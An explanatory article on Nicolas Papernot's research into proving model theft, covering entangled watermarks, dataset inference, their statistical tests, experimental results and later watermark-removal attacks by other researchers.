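# Nicolas Papernot on proving that a model was stolen: entangled watermarks and dataset inference

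## What an owner has to prove, and why ordinary watermarks fail

Model stealing is copying a trained machine-learning model without its owner's permission. Building a good model takes expensive computation, often private data, and some ingenuity, and a copy can cost much less. Many owners also have to let strangers use their models to earn money from them. A company that sells image recognition over the internet lets any customer send pictures and get answers, and a customer who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them. Researchers call this *model extraction*. The owner's original is the *victim model*, and a model the owner believes is a copy is the *suspect model*.

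Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, has written about both stealing models and defending against theft. According to his profile in Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, he holds posts in engineering, computer science and law, and co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program. In 2021 his group published two ways for an owner to show that a suspect model came from theirs. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, which Hengrui Jia, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Varun Chandrasekaran and Papernot presented at the USENIX Security conference in August, describes how to train a secret behaviour into the model so that copies inherit it. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, ICLR 2021) proposes leaving the model unchanged and testing whether the suspect treats the owner's training data differently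 from other data. The watermarking work came first, and Maini and colleagues cite a 2020 version of it, objecting that the method makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Both papers start by conceding that models are hard to protect from theft. Jia and colleagues write that it is difficult to defend against extraction without giving up significant accuracy. Maini and colleagues call it impossible to prevent every form of stealing without making the model worse for legitimate users. A thief can make queries look like a customer's and spread them over many IP addresses. Answers good enough to be worth paying for are also good enough to train on, so an owner who makes them less precise hurts customers as well as thieves. This argument is based on practice rather than a proof, and it doesn't rule out measures that make extraction slower or more expensive. In the blog post *Is this model mine?*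 (2021), Maini, Yaghini and Papernot call the observation "pessimistic but realistic" and add that an owner who cannot prevent theft may still be able to detect it. Papernot was still speaking on model theft and defences against it in July 2023, at a Vector Institute workshop that Ali (2023) describes in *Vector community explores data privacy research at Machine Learning Privacy and Security*.

The question matters in 2026 because AI companies now accuse their rivals of extraction on a huge scale. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven labs based in China and attributed over 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic's first such accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), relied mainly on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. That evidence points to whoever sent the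 queries but does not by itself show what a finished model learned from the answers.

### Three kinds of theft

Extraction needs the least access. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, describe it as an attack on the model's confidentiality, in which the adversary sends inputs and observes predictions, through an online service or a phone that runs the model, and tries to recover what is inside the model. How much the adversary learns from each prediction depends on the service. Some services return a score for every possible class, such as 90% cat and 7% fox for a picture of a cat. Others return only the winning label. Even then, the adversary can collect unlabelled pictures, have the victim model label them, and train a model on the result.

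A thief may instead take the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. An insider can do this, and so can anyone if the owner has released the model for academic but not commercial use. Maini and colleagues ask how OpenAI could enforce such a restriction if it released its language model GPT-3. The thief can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, or use it to teach a new model on artificial inputs, without the original data.

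The last possibility is that a thief steals the training data and trains a new model on it from scratch, without using the victim model. This makes it hard to prove theft with any mark inside the model, because the new model can't learn a mark that isn't in the stolen data.

Maini and colleagues argue that all of these copies contain information from the owner's training data, directly or indirectly. That seems right, but an extracted copy may also owe much to data that the thief already had. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Papernot co-authored, found that the success of extraction depends more on the attacker's own access to data like the victim's than on the choice of queries. It also found that, contrary to the usual assumption, extraction often does not save the attacker the cost of collecting and labelling data. An honest competitor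 with similar data may also arrive at a similar model, so similar performance is not proof of theft. The owner needs evidence that would be absent from an *independent model*, one built without the owner's model or data.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Szyller and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of a dispute over model ownership. An accuser claims that a suspect model derives from their own and presents evidence, such as a watermark or a fingerprint.

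A *watermark* is a secret set of inputs on which the owner has trained the model to give unexpected answers. For example, the owner of a model that classifies handwritten digits might add a small white square, the *trigger*, to one corner of some images of a 3 and train the model to label them 7. Later the owner sends new images of 3s with the square to the suspected model. The share it labels 7 is the *watermark success rate*. The same share on a model that never had the watermark is the *false watermark rate*, and the owner's case depends on the gap between the two. Maini and colleagues trace the idea to work by Uchida and colleagues in 2017, which embedded watermarks in neural networks, and by Adi and colleagues in 2018, which used them as signatures of ownership.

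A *fingerprint* is evidence of origin that the owner finds in the model's ordinary behaviour, without having inserted anything in training. Dataset inference relies on this kind of evidence. It works on models already in use and doesn't reduce their accuracy, whereas a watermark requires the owner to plan ahead, change the training and usually accept a slightly worse model. The watermark's advantage is that the owner chose the strange answer arbitrarily, so it is hard to see why an independent model would give the same one. An owner who relies on a fingerprint must show that an independent model would not behave the same way, which can be difficult when two companies have trained on much the same kind of data.

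The owner's access to the suspect model also limits the evidence. With *black-box* access, the owner sees only the model's outputs, like any other customer. *White-box* access includes the parameters, which a rival is unlikely to share voluntarily. Maini and colleagues imagine both parties giving their models to a neutral arbitrator, such as a court.

### Why a copy loses the mark

A thief who copies a model's parameters also copies its watermark, which stays in place at least until the thief tries to remove it. In extraction, the thief builds a new model using only a list of inputs and the old model's answers, so the watermark may not carry over. Jia and colleagues show this difficulty with a model small enough to write out.

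The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 or 0. Ordinary inputs have both numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The owner adds a watermark by requiring the model to output 1 whenever x₂ = −1, whatever x₁ is. No ordinary input has x₂ = −1, so customers never notice the watermark.

A thief now sends ordinary inputs, records the answers and trains a copy. The copy learns roughly

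σ(0.96·x₁ + 1.08·x₂ − 1),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a result above 0.5 counts as the answer 1. On ordinary inputs this works well. For x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8 the sum inside the brackets is about 0.73, σ of that is 0.67, and the copy correctly answers 1. Now try a watermark input, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −1. The sum is 0.48 − 1.08 − 1 = −1.6, which σ turns into 0.17. The copy answers 0 where the victim answers 1. Nor would another choice of x₁ help the owner, since for any x₁ between 0 and 1 the result stays below 0.25.

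The watermark vanished without any special effort by the thief, who may not have known it existed. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the victim computes the same formula as the copy, but with one extra term inside the brackets, 10·max(0, −x₂). For every ordinary input, x₂ is zero or more, so the extra term is zero and the two models give identical answers. At x₂ = −1, the term is 10, which forces the victim's answer to 1. However many ordinary queries the thief sends, none of the answers depend on the extra term. The thief's training data is therefore the same whether or not the victim is watermarked, and nothing in it would lead the copy to learn the term.

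Large networks have spare capacity, and an ordinary watermark uses it. The owner makes the model memorise some odd pairs of inputs and answers that have little to do with its real task, and the network can store them in neurons that ordinary inputs hardly activate. This separation keeps the watermark from disturbing customers, but it also means the mark can be lost through extraction or through compression, in which someone shrinks a network by discarding the parts that contribute little to its normal work. Jia and colleagues make the model handle watermark inputs and ordinary inputs with the same neurons, so that a copy that learns the task tends to pick up the mark too. Dataset inference avoids the problem by looking for traces of the owner's training data, which a copy has to absorb in some form to be any good.

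### An ownership claim as a hypothesis test

Even when a watermark survives extraction, the copy might give the owner's answers on only some of the watermark inputs, and an independent model will sometimes give them by chance. The owner has to show, with a hypothesis test, that the suspect gives those answers too often for chance to be a plausible explanation. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the suspect is independent, and measures how surprising the observed answers would be if that were true.

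Suppose the suspect sorts images into ten classes. The owner sends it 100 watermark inputs and receives the chosen answer on 19. If an independent model hit on that answer by chance one time in ten, the owner should expect about 10. The standard deviation of the observed share, a measure of how far it would typically stray from 10% through luck, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03. The result therefore lies

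z = (0.19 − 0.10) / 0.03 = 3

standard deviations above expectation. On the usual bell-curve approximation, luck alone would produce a result at least this high about once in 740 tries. An exact count with the binomial distribution is less flattering, at about once in 220. Either figure meets the 95% confidence that Jia and colleagues report for their claims, and the stricter threshold of 1% that Maini and colleagues give as an example. So a copy can miss four watermark inputs in five and still look guilty.

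This p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The blog post by Maini and colleagues makes a common mistake in describing it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A judge cannot tell from the p-value alone how likely the suspect is to be a copy. An owner who tests 200 independent models at the 1% threshold should expect to wrongly accuse about two of them.

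The formal definition in *Dataset Inference* treats the two possible errors differently. The owner may reveal at most a fixed number of private examples and must then either claim theft or return "inconclusive", with no option to declare the suspect innocent. When the owner claims theft, the chance of a *false positive* (accusing an independent model) must be below a limit set in advance. That limit does not apply to *false negatives*, in which a stolen model escapes, so a suspect whose result is "inconclusive" may still be a copy.

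The test assumes that an independently trained model would give the watermark label 10% of the time. That is the right rate for a model that picks among ten classes at random, but a model worth stealing is much more accurate than that. Shown a 3 with a white square in the corner, a competent independent model will nearly always answer 3. Its false watermark rate might be 1%, in which case the test is too lenient and would miss some stolen models. With another trigger, the test could be too strict. If the added pattern happens to look like part of a 7, independent models may answer 7 on 15 inputs in 100, and then the suspect's 19 is only 1.1 standard deviations above expectation, which is hardly evidence of theft. The calculation also treats the 100 answers as statistically independent, but the inputs all carry the same trigger, and a model that mistakes it for a 7 once is likely to do so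 repeatedly.

More queries do not correct a wrong baseline. Suppose independent models give the owner's chosen answer 12% of the time, but the owner assumes 10%. With 100 inputs, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With 10,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.003, and an independent model that scores 12% is nearly seven standard deviations above the expected rate. The owner can get a better baseline by training some models without the watermark and measuring how often they give the chosen answer, but then has to argue that those models are representative of one that a stranger built with other data and another design.

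## Entangled watermarks: training a mark that copies inherit

Jia and colleagues developed Entangled Watermark Embedding to make copies of a model easier to distinguish from independent models. They choose watermark inputs that an independent model should rarely label the owner's way. They also train the victim model to process those inputs much as it processes ordinary ones, so that copies are more likely to inherit the watermark.

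### Choosing the watermark inputs

The owner first picks two classes. Inputs from the *source class* will carry the trigger, and the model will learn to mislabel them as the *target class*. In the earlier example of the white square, the source class is 3 and the target class is 7. An unmarked model should be unlikely to confuse the two. The source inputs can also come from another dataset. Jia and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits for some models that recognise clothing.

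A trigger that makes the input look like the target class would incriminate honest competitors. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate how strongly a small change in each part of the image would alter the mixing of watermark inputs with real target-class inputs inside the model, and put the trigger where the effect is largest. An optional further step, included in the main experiments, adjusts the watermark inputs so that a separate, unmarked model becomes less confident that they belong to the target class. This step protects honest competitors more directly.

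### Mixing the two groups inside the model

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, which we can picture as a point in space. After ordinary watermark training, the points for watermark inputs form their own cluster, away from the real members of the target class. Jia and colleagues bring the clusters together using the *soft nearest neighbour loss* (SNNL), which Papernot had studied earlier with Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton.

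Suppose there are N points, each belonging to one of two groups. For point i, draw one of the other points at random, with nearby points much likelier to come up than distant ones. The probability of drawing a point from the same group as i is

pᵢ = ( Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T), over all other points j in the same group ) / ( Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T), over all other points k )

and the loss averages this over all the points:

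SNNL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log pᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of point i, and T, the *temperature*, sets how quickly the odds fall with distance. At a low temperature only the closest neighbours matter.

Take two watermark inputs and two real members of the target class. If each pair sits close together and far from the other pair, pᵢ is almost 1 and the loss is almost 0. If all four points are equally far apart, only one of the three possible neighbours belongs to the same group, so pᵢ is 1/3 and the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. A high value therefore means that the groups overlap, which is what the owner wants. Training makes the total loss as small as possible, so the SNNL enters it with a minus sign:

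L = L_CE − κ · Σₗ SNNLₗ

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the model assigns high probability to the labels in its training data. The sum runs over the layers l of the network, each with its own temperature, which is also adjusted during training. The weight κ (kappa) sets how much mixing matters relative to correct answers. Raising it makes the watermark more robust but the model less accurate. In one set of trials, a κ of around 10 gave a watermark success rate of about 40% and left accuracy close to that of an unmarked model. Much larger values raised the success rate towards 100% but sharply reduced accuracy.

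The owner trains normally on r batches of ordinary data, with κ set to zero. The owner then trains on one batch that combines watermark inputs with real examples of the target class, all labelled as the target class, with κ above zero, and repeats the cycle. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, extraction could remove the mark when r was above 3, and accuracy fell a lot when r was below 1.

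On Fashion MNIST, marks survived better when the source and target classes looked alike, because similar inputs are easier to mix. But an independent model is also more likely to confuse similar classes, so choosing the pair for durability may raise the false watermark rate.

The mark should survive copying because the answers to a thief's ordinary queries depend on the features the victim model uses to recognise the target class. If watermark inputs produce the same features, a copy that learns those features should give those inputs the same label. Jia and colleagues looked for these shared features in a small digit-recognition model with 32 hidden neurons. With an ordinary watermark, marked inputs activated fewer and different neurons than unmarked inputs did. With entanglement, the two activation patterns were much more alike.

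For a copy to inherit the mark, marked and ordinary inputs must have overlapping representations, not just activate the same neurons. In the two-input example, the neuron that encoded the mark also responded to ordinary inputs, but the copy lost the mark because ordinary inputs never entered the range where the mark showed. Even with overlapping representations, a copy that starts from random parameters may solve the task with different features. Overlap therefore makes the mark likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

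### The 2021 results

Jia and colleagues compared entangled watermarks with ordinary ones in six settings. Besides Fashion MNIST, they used MNIST (handwritten digits), Speech Commands (recordings of ten spoken words), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They gave the thief the victim model's design and its training inputs without the labels. The thief had the victim model label those inputs, then trained a new model on the labelled inputs.

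| Task | Victim's accuracy, ordinary mark | Victim's accuracy, entangled mark | Success rate on copy, ordinary mark | Success rate on copy, entangled mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.31% | 65.68% |
| Fashion MNIST | 90.48% | 90.31% | 8.96% | 58.10% |
| Speech Commands | 98.11% | 97.50% | 3.55% | 41.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, deeper network | 91.64% | 88.33% | 5.68% | 24.63% |
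| CIFAR-100 | 54.11% | 53.85% | 8.31% | 21.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 85.41% | 7.83% | 18.74% |

After subtracting the false watermark rate, the watermark success rate in copies averaged 38.39% for the entangled mark and 5.77% for the ordinary one. Entanglement lowered accuracy by 0.81 points on average and 3.31 at worst, compared with a model that had an ordinary watermark. The drop from an unmarked model could be larger. Training also used 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

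Jia and colleagues assumed that independent models hit the target class one time in ten, and calculated that any rate above 23% needs only about 30 queries for a claim at 95% confidence. The weakest result, on CIFAR-10, needs just under 100. The results varied widely around their averages, with a margin of 12.3 points either way on CIFAR-10 and 22.39 on Speech Commands, so an unlucky owner could end up with a much weaker mark. On CIFAR-10 the mark was already weak before anyone copied it, since the victim model gave the chosen answer on only 25.74% of watermark inputs, after the same subtraction.

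The deeper network in the table is a ResNet, a common design with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. These shortcuts make entanglement harder because they preserve the features that set a watermark input apart. In such networks, Jia and colleagues could not entangle marks made from the model's own data without hurting accuracy, so they used pictures from other datasets instead. The method also did worse as the number of classes grew. Jia and colleagues described scaling it to complex tasks without a large loss of accuracy as an open problem.

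### A thief who knows about the mark

Jia and colleagues also tested thieves who suspect an entangled watermark and try to remove it. A standard way to remove hidden behaviour is to delete the neurons that ordinary inputs seldom activate, but thieves who did this lost more than 40 points of accuracy before the watermark's success rate fell below 20%. A thief can instead screen queries and answer the suspicious ones at random. On Fashion MNIST, two off-the-shelf detectors caught 99.93% and 92.82% of watermark inputs, but they also flagged so many ordinary ones that accuracy fell by 7 and 8.64 points.

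The watermark weakened more when the thief knew the trigger and every setting except the two classes. The thief guessed the pair and trained the copy to separate the supposed watermark inputs from the target class. On Fashion MNIST, the watermark's success rate fell from 48.81% to 22.82% after a wrong guess and to 6.34% after a right one. On MNIST, it fell from 41.62% to 30.14% after a wrong guess and to 0.08% after a right one. Ten classes give 90 possible pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that training a model for each would defeat the purpose of stealing one. They accept that a thief who knows everything can remove the mark completely. They compare the secret settings to a cryptographic key, but that comparison holds only if a thief without the key cannot remove the mark.

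### Outside tests, and where to set the bar

In the same year, Lee, Song and colleagues attacked 11 watermarking schemes in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) and concluded that all of them were broken. Only the entangled scheme's inventors had tested their own scheme against model stealing. Lee and colleagues trained copies on images that the victim model had labelled, some from the task itself and some from other datasets. The copies gave the owner's answer on 99.93% of watermark inputs for MNIST, 75.78% for German road signs, 52.02% for CIFAR-10, 35.68% for CIFAR-100 and 8.04% for the 200-class TinyImageNet. When the thief knew which scheme the owner had used, the rates fell to 96.20%, 25.00%, 37.62%, 21.35% and 6.70%.

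Their final tally counts a mark as removed once its success rate drops below 80%, provided that the thief loses no more than five points of accuracy. That bar is too high for this scheme. The entangled victim models scored about 63% on CIFAR-100 and 15.54% on CIFAR-10 before any attack, so they would have failed without a theft. Lee and colleagues call these starting rates already too low for an ownership claim. For CIFAR-10 that is reasonable, since random guessing gives 10%. For CIFAR-100, guessing gives 1%, and an independent model would need some peculiar reason to reach 63%, or even the 35.68% of the copy. The original test asks only for a rate clearly above the false watermark rate, and by that standard the owner could probably prove that most of these copies were stolen. Lee and colleagues themselves concede that a minimum rate for proving ownership is hard to set. (It is odd that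 the CIFAR-10 copy gave the owner's answer more often than the victim model did, and that pair of figures deserves little weight.)

Their conclusion has stronger support when the thief has taken the parameters. Ten more rounds of training on other data lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 4.57%, which no test could distinguish from an independent model's rate.

One ordinary watermark also survived copying better than the theory of entanglement would suggest. It consisted of pictures unrelated to the task, all with the same false label, and CIFAR-10 copies kept it with a 95.26% success rate. The thief in these experiments also sent the model pictures from outside the task, which may have exposed behaviour that ordinary inputs would have missed. If so, entanglement matters most against a thief who uses only ordinary inputs, the case Jia and colleagues designed it for.

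It is fairer to set the threshold by measuring how unmarked models score. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) generated 100 random watermarks per scheme and tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it about 5% of the time. For the entangled scheme, the thresholds were 5.18% on CIFAR-10 and 16.38% on ImageNet, both far below 80%.

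Even by this standard, none of the 11 schemes they studied withstood every attack, but the entangled mark was among the hardest to remove. On ImageNet, no other scheme kept more of its mark under the best attack, and the thief lost three points of accuracy with the entangled mark, compared with at most two with the others. It was also the only mark there to survive every attack that altered the victim model's parameters, though training a fresh copy did remove it. When Lukas and colleagues embedded it in a 50-layer ResNet, the model lost about one point of accuracy, so scaling up was less of an obstacle than the 2021 authors feared.

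### Removal without the secret

The most damaging test is in *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which first got much better results from the entangled scheme than its inventors had. On CIFAR-10, the victim model gave the chosen answer on 99.88% of watermark inputs, and copies made by two extraction methods did so on 99.65% and 99.32%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the rate for copies was about 60%. Jia and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues all used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, yet their victim models' success rates ranged from about 16% to nearly 100%. The mark's success evidently depends a great deal on tuning.

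Xiao and colleagues then built a removal method aimed at entangled marks. A watermark input is an ordinary input with an alteration and a false label, so the model must learn a boundary between the two versions, and the method disturbs such boundaries. On the watermarked CIFAR-10 model, the watermark's success rate fell by about 91 points, to 8.75%, while accuracy fell by 0.54 points. On a copy, the success rate fell from 99.65% to 5.88%, and accuracy again fell by less than one point. The thief doesn't need to know the trigger or the pair of classes, so keeping them secret no longer protects the mark as a cryptographic key would.

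Xiao and colleagues stand to gain from this result because they propose a rival watermark. Theirs groups varied pictures from outside the task into one invented class, so it lacks the boundaries that their attack disturbs and does well against it. But their case against the older scheme doesn't depend on the new method. They write that earlier removal methods fail against entangled marks, though in their own measurements one of those methods cut the CIFAR-10 rate to 12.65% while lowering accuracy by less than two points.

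That 12.65% is low enough to clear a thief, because Xiao and colleagues found that models with no watermark at all gave the owner's answer on 17.53% of the watermark inputs. The figure also changes the earlier example of a suspect that gives the chosen answer on 19 of 100 inputs. Against an assumed baseline of 10%, that was three standard deviations too many. With a baseline of 17.53%, the standard deviation is √(0.1753 × 0.8247 / 100) = 0.038, and

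z = (0.19 − 0.1753) / 0.038 ≈ 0.4.

An independent model would get at least 19 hits about 40% of the time, so 19 hits would prove nothing. The owner would need about 25 to reach 95% confidence. A copy that scores 99% is still easy to identify, but the faint marks in the 2021 experiments leave much less room for error.

An owner also can't use a baseline from someone else's experiment. Lukas and colleagues put the threshold for this scheme on CIFAR-10 at 5.18%, less than a third of the rate that Xiao and colleagues measured on unmarked models for the same dataset. The two groups used different networks and watermark inputs. An owner who applied the 5.18% threshold to Xiao and colleagues' watermark would accuse almost every independent model of being stolen.

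## Dataset inference: testing a suspect for the owner's training data

Dataset inference relies on an argument by Maini and colleagues that every stolen copy of a model carries traces of the owner's training data. A copy should therefore respond a little differently to the owner's training examples than to other examples of the same kind, while an independent model should not. The method doesn't add a mark to the model, so a thief has no mark to remove.

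The difference shows in the *prediction margin*, the distance between an input and the point where the model would change its answer. Training pushes the boundaries of the wrong classes away from each training example. A new example did not influence the boundaries, so its margin tends to be smaller. But margins vary a lot, and many new examples have larger margins than many training examples.

### Why one example is not enough

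*Membership inference* means guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. It is usually an attack on privacy. If a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was among them also learns that the person has cancer.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, a paper that Papernot co-authored, showed that the attack works even on a model that returns only labels. A simple version guesses that an example was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. When half the examples are training examples, this guess is right with probability

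1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2,

so a model that scores 100% on its training data and 90% on new data gives the attacker 55%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did better by estimating each example's distance from the model's decision boundary, but all their attacks weakened as the training set grew and the gap between the two accuracies shrank.

Maini and colleagues explain how an owner can succeed where this attacker fails, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two blocks of numbers. The first block, x₁, is a fixed pattern u multiplied by the label, so it always gives away the right answer. The second block, x₂, is D numbers of pure noise with variance σ². The model computes

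f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and answers with the sign of the result. Its margin on an example is y·f(x).

Training starts with all the weights at zero, visits each of the m training examples once, and adds y times the example to the weights. At the end, w₂ is the sum of the noise in all the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The noise in a new example has nothing to do with that sum, so on average it adds nothing to the margin. A training example meets its own noise inside the sum. Multiplying the noise by itself gives D squares that average σ² each, and so

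average margin on training data − average margin on new data = D·σ².

The noise of the other training examples also moves each margin up or down at random, with a standard deviation of about σ²·√(mD). The gap is therefore only √(D/m) standard deviations wide. With 50,000 training examples and D = 900, that is 0.13. An attacker who sees one example can do no better than set a cut-off halfway between the two averages, and will be right with probability

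Φ(½·√(D/m)) ≈ 0.527,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. This is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Maini and colleagues report 0.526 in their text, but the formula in their theorem, 1 − Φ(−√(D/2m)), gives 0.538. Their appendix derives the formula as an upper bound, from the chance that a random training example has a larger margin than a random new one. Picking the training example out of such a pair is easier than judging one example alone. The 0.526 figure fits judging one example at a time with the single cut-off, and the argument holds with either number.

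The owner can average the margins of all m training examples and compare the result with the average for m new ones. Averaging leaves the gap at D·σ² but shrinks the standard deviation of the difference to σ²·√(2D), which no longer depends on m. The owner is then right with probability Φ(√D / (2√2)), so for D = 900 the chance of error is about 10⁻²⁶.

That near-certainty depends on using all 50,000 training examples, and an owner with private data wants to reveal as few as possible. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, point out that with few examples the success rate falls back towards one half. By their version of the formula, with D still at 900, ten examples from each group would give the right verdict 56% of the time and 50 examples 63%. Reaching 99% would take about 2,400. The linear model explains why pooling helps, but not why ten examples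 might be enough for a real network. The gap would have to be much wider relative to the spread than it is here, and only experiments can show whether it is.

A recent experiment with a language model shows how much pooling evidence across documents can help. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched documents in pairs and inserted one of each pair at random. At a 1% false positive rate, they could identify only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. With 13 pairs pooled, a test at the 5% level would detect the training 80% of the time. For comparison, they had a second model with the same training except for the inserted documents. No real owner would have such a model. When they used an earlier public version of the model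 instead, the same test needed 87 pairs.

### Measuring the margin of a real network

A deep network's decision boundaries are too complicated to describe with a formula, so the owner has to search for them. Maini and colleagues propose one search method for white-box access and another for black-box access.

The white-box method, *MinGD*, searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model classify it as a particular wrong class. It takes up to 500 small steps, guided by gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. The owner repeats the search for every class and with three measures of distance: the sum of all the pixel changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. With ten classes, this gives 30 numbers per image. For CIFAR-100, the owner searches only the ten classes to which the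 model assigns the highest probability.

The black-box method, *Blind Walk*, needs only the model's labels. The owner picks a small random pattern of pixel changes and adds it to the image repeatedly until the label changes or 50 steps have passed. The distance covered roughly measures the margin. Ten walks with each of three kinds of random noise again give 30 numbers. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had already found that a model's resistance to random noise could be used as a proxy for distance from the boundary.

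Blind Walk often gave stronger evidence than MinGD, although it uses less information. Maini and colleagues conjecture that MinGD is too good at finding the nearest mistake. Neural networks have small pockets of error close to almost any image, including the ones they trained on, and a gradient search finds them. A random walk usually misses these pockets and measures how far the image can move in a typical direction before the model misclassifies it. Their other conjectured explanation is numerical instability in the gradients.

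### From margins to a verdict

The owner then turns each list of 30 numbers into a single score. Maini and colleagues do this with a *confidence regressor*, a small two-layer neural network. The owner measures the victim model's margins on private examples that it was trained on and public examples that it was not. The owner then trains the regressor to give the private examples lower scores. For CIFAR-10, the private data were the 50,000 standard training images and the public data the 10,000 test images.

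The owner then measures margins on the suspect model and feeds them to the same regressor. This assumes that membership leaves much the same pattern in a copy as in the victim model, even if the copy has a different design. In their blog post, Maini and colleagues suggest that training the regressor on several kinds of stolen model would make the test more robust.

Finally, the owner takes equal numbers of private and public examples and compares their average scores on the suspect with a one-sided t-test. The test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance. Suppose the public examples score 1 point higher on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. With ten examples in each group, the difference is 2.2 standard errors, and p is about 0.02. With 50 in each, it is 5 standard errors, and p is about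 one in a million.

If p is below the chosen limit, the verdict is "stolen", and otherwise it is "inconclusive". The suspect's behaviour on public data serves as the baseline, so the owner doesn't have to estimate how often other people's models would give a strange answer, which a watermark requires. But the comparison is fair only if the sole difference between the private and public examples is that the victim trained on the private ones.

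### The 2021 results

Maini and colleagues used a 28-layer network as the victim model for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested SVHN, a dataset of street-level photographs of house numbers. The table gives approximate p-values for Blind Walk with ten revealed private examples.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim model itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
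| Victim's parameters, fine-tuned | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Victim's parameters, data-free copying | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| Stolen data, new design | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Stolen data plus the victim's answers | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Queries, labels only | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
| Queries, scores for every class | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 | 10⁻¹ |

Dataset inference easily detected fine-tuned copies, since they start with everything the victim model learned. Its advantage over watermarks looks greatest here, because further training erased the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10. Data-free copying, in which the thief trains a new model on artificial images that the victim model labels, was much harder to detect. Maini and colleagues included it as an attack designed to evade their test, and the test's p-values of around 10⁻² on both CIFAR datasets are borderline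 at the 1% level.

Copies made by querying gave mixed results. On CIFAR-100, the p-value was about 10⁻¹, so ten examples were not enough to accuse the thief. Maini and colleagues note that such a thief uses the victim model only to label pictures, which passes on little private knowledge. Shafran and colleagues later found, consistent with this, that the victim's labels reveal little more about its decision boundaries once an attacker has even a small amount of data like the victim's. The choice of pictures may also have mattered, since the thief used 500,000 images selected for their similarity to CIFAR-10, even when copying the CIFAR-100 model.

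The paper's main result is that an owner can claim with more than 99% confidence (a p-value below 1%) that a model was stolen, while revealing only 50 training examples. Fifty examples were enough for most of the attacks, and 20 were often enough. For the CIFAR-100 copy made from full scores, the owner needed 40 examples with Blind Walk but only 20 with MinGD, so access to the parameters sometimes helps.

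The smallest p-values in the table should be read with some caution. Maini and colleagues repeated each test 100 times on randomly sampled examples and combined the results with the harmonic mean, which the smallest values dominate. If 99 tests gave p = 0.1 and one gave p = 0.000001, the combined figure would be about 0.0001. An owner who runs the test once on ten examples may therefore get much weaker evidence than the table suggests. Szyller and colleagues also found that the independent models in the last row, which look safe, were a flawed control because they had learned from the same public data as the regressor.

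Maini and colleagues also tested the case where a thief mixes stolen data with their own. They trained SVHN models on a separate set of house numbers plus a fraction of the victim's data. With 30% of the victim's data included, ten examples gave p = 0.008, compared with 0.31 when none was included, so diluting the stolen data would not by itself hide the theft.

For ImageNet, they took three ready-made models of different designs, treated one as the victim, and checked whether the test could detect that the other two were trained on the same data. With ten examples, the test gave p-values of about 10⁻³ or lower. This suggests that dataset inference can work even when the training set has over a million images. But they included no independent ImageNet model to check for false positives, and they did not test copies made by querying, because extraction at that scale was not yet practical.

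### What the test costs

Blind Walk needs fewer than 30,000 queries for 100 examples, or up to 300 per example. An owner who compares ten private examples with ten public ones would send about 6,000 queries, whereas the entangled watermarks in the 2021 experiments needed 100 or fewer. Maini and colleagues found that ten measurements per example usually worked about as well as 30, which would cut the queries by about two-thirds. With 15 or more examples, revealing another one helped more than measuring the same ones further. But in a black-box test, the owner has to send private data to the suspected company.

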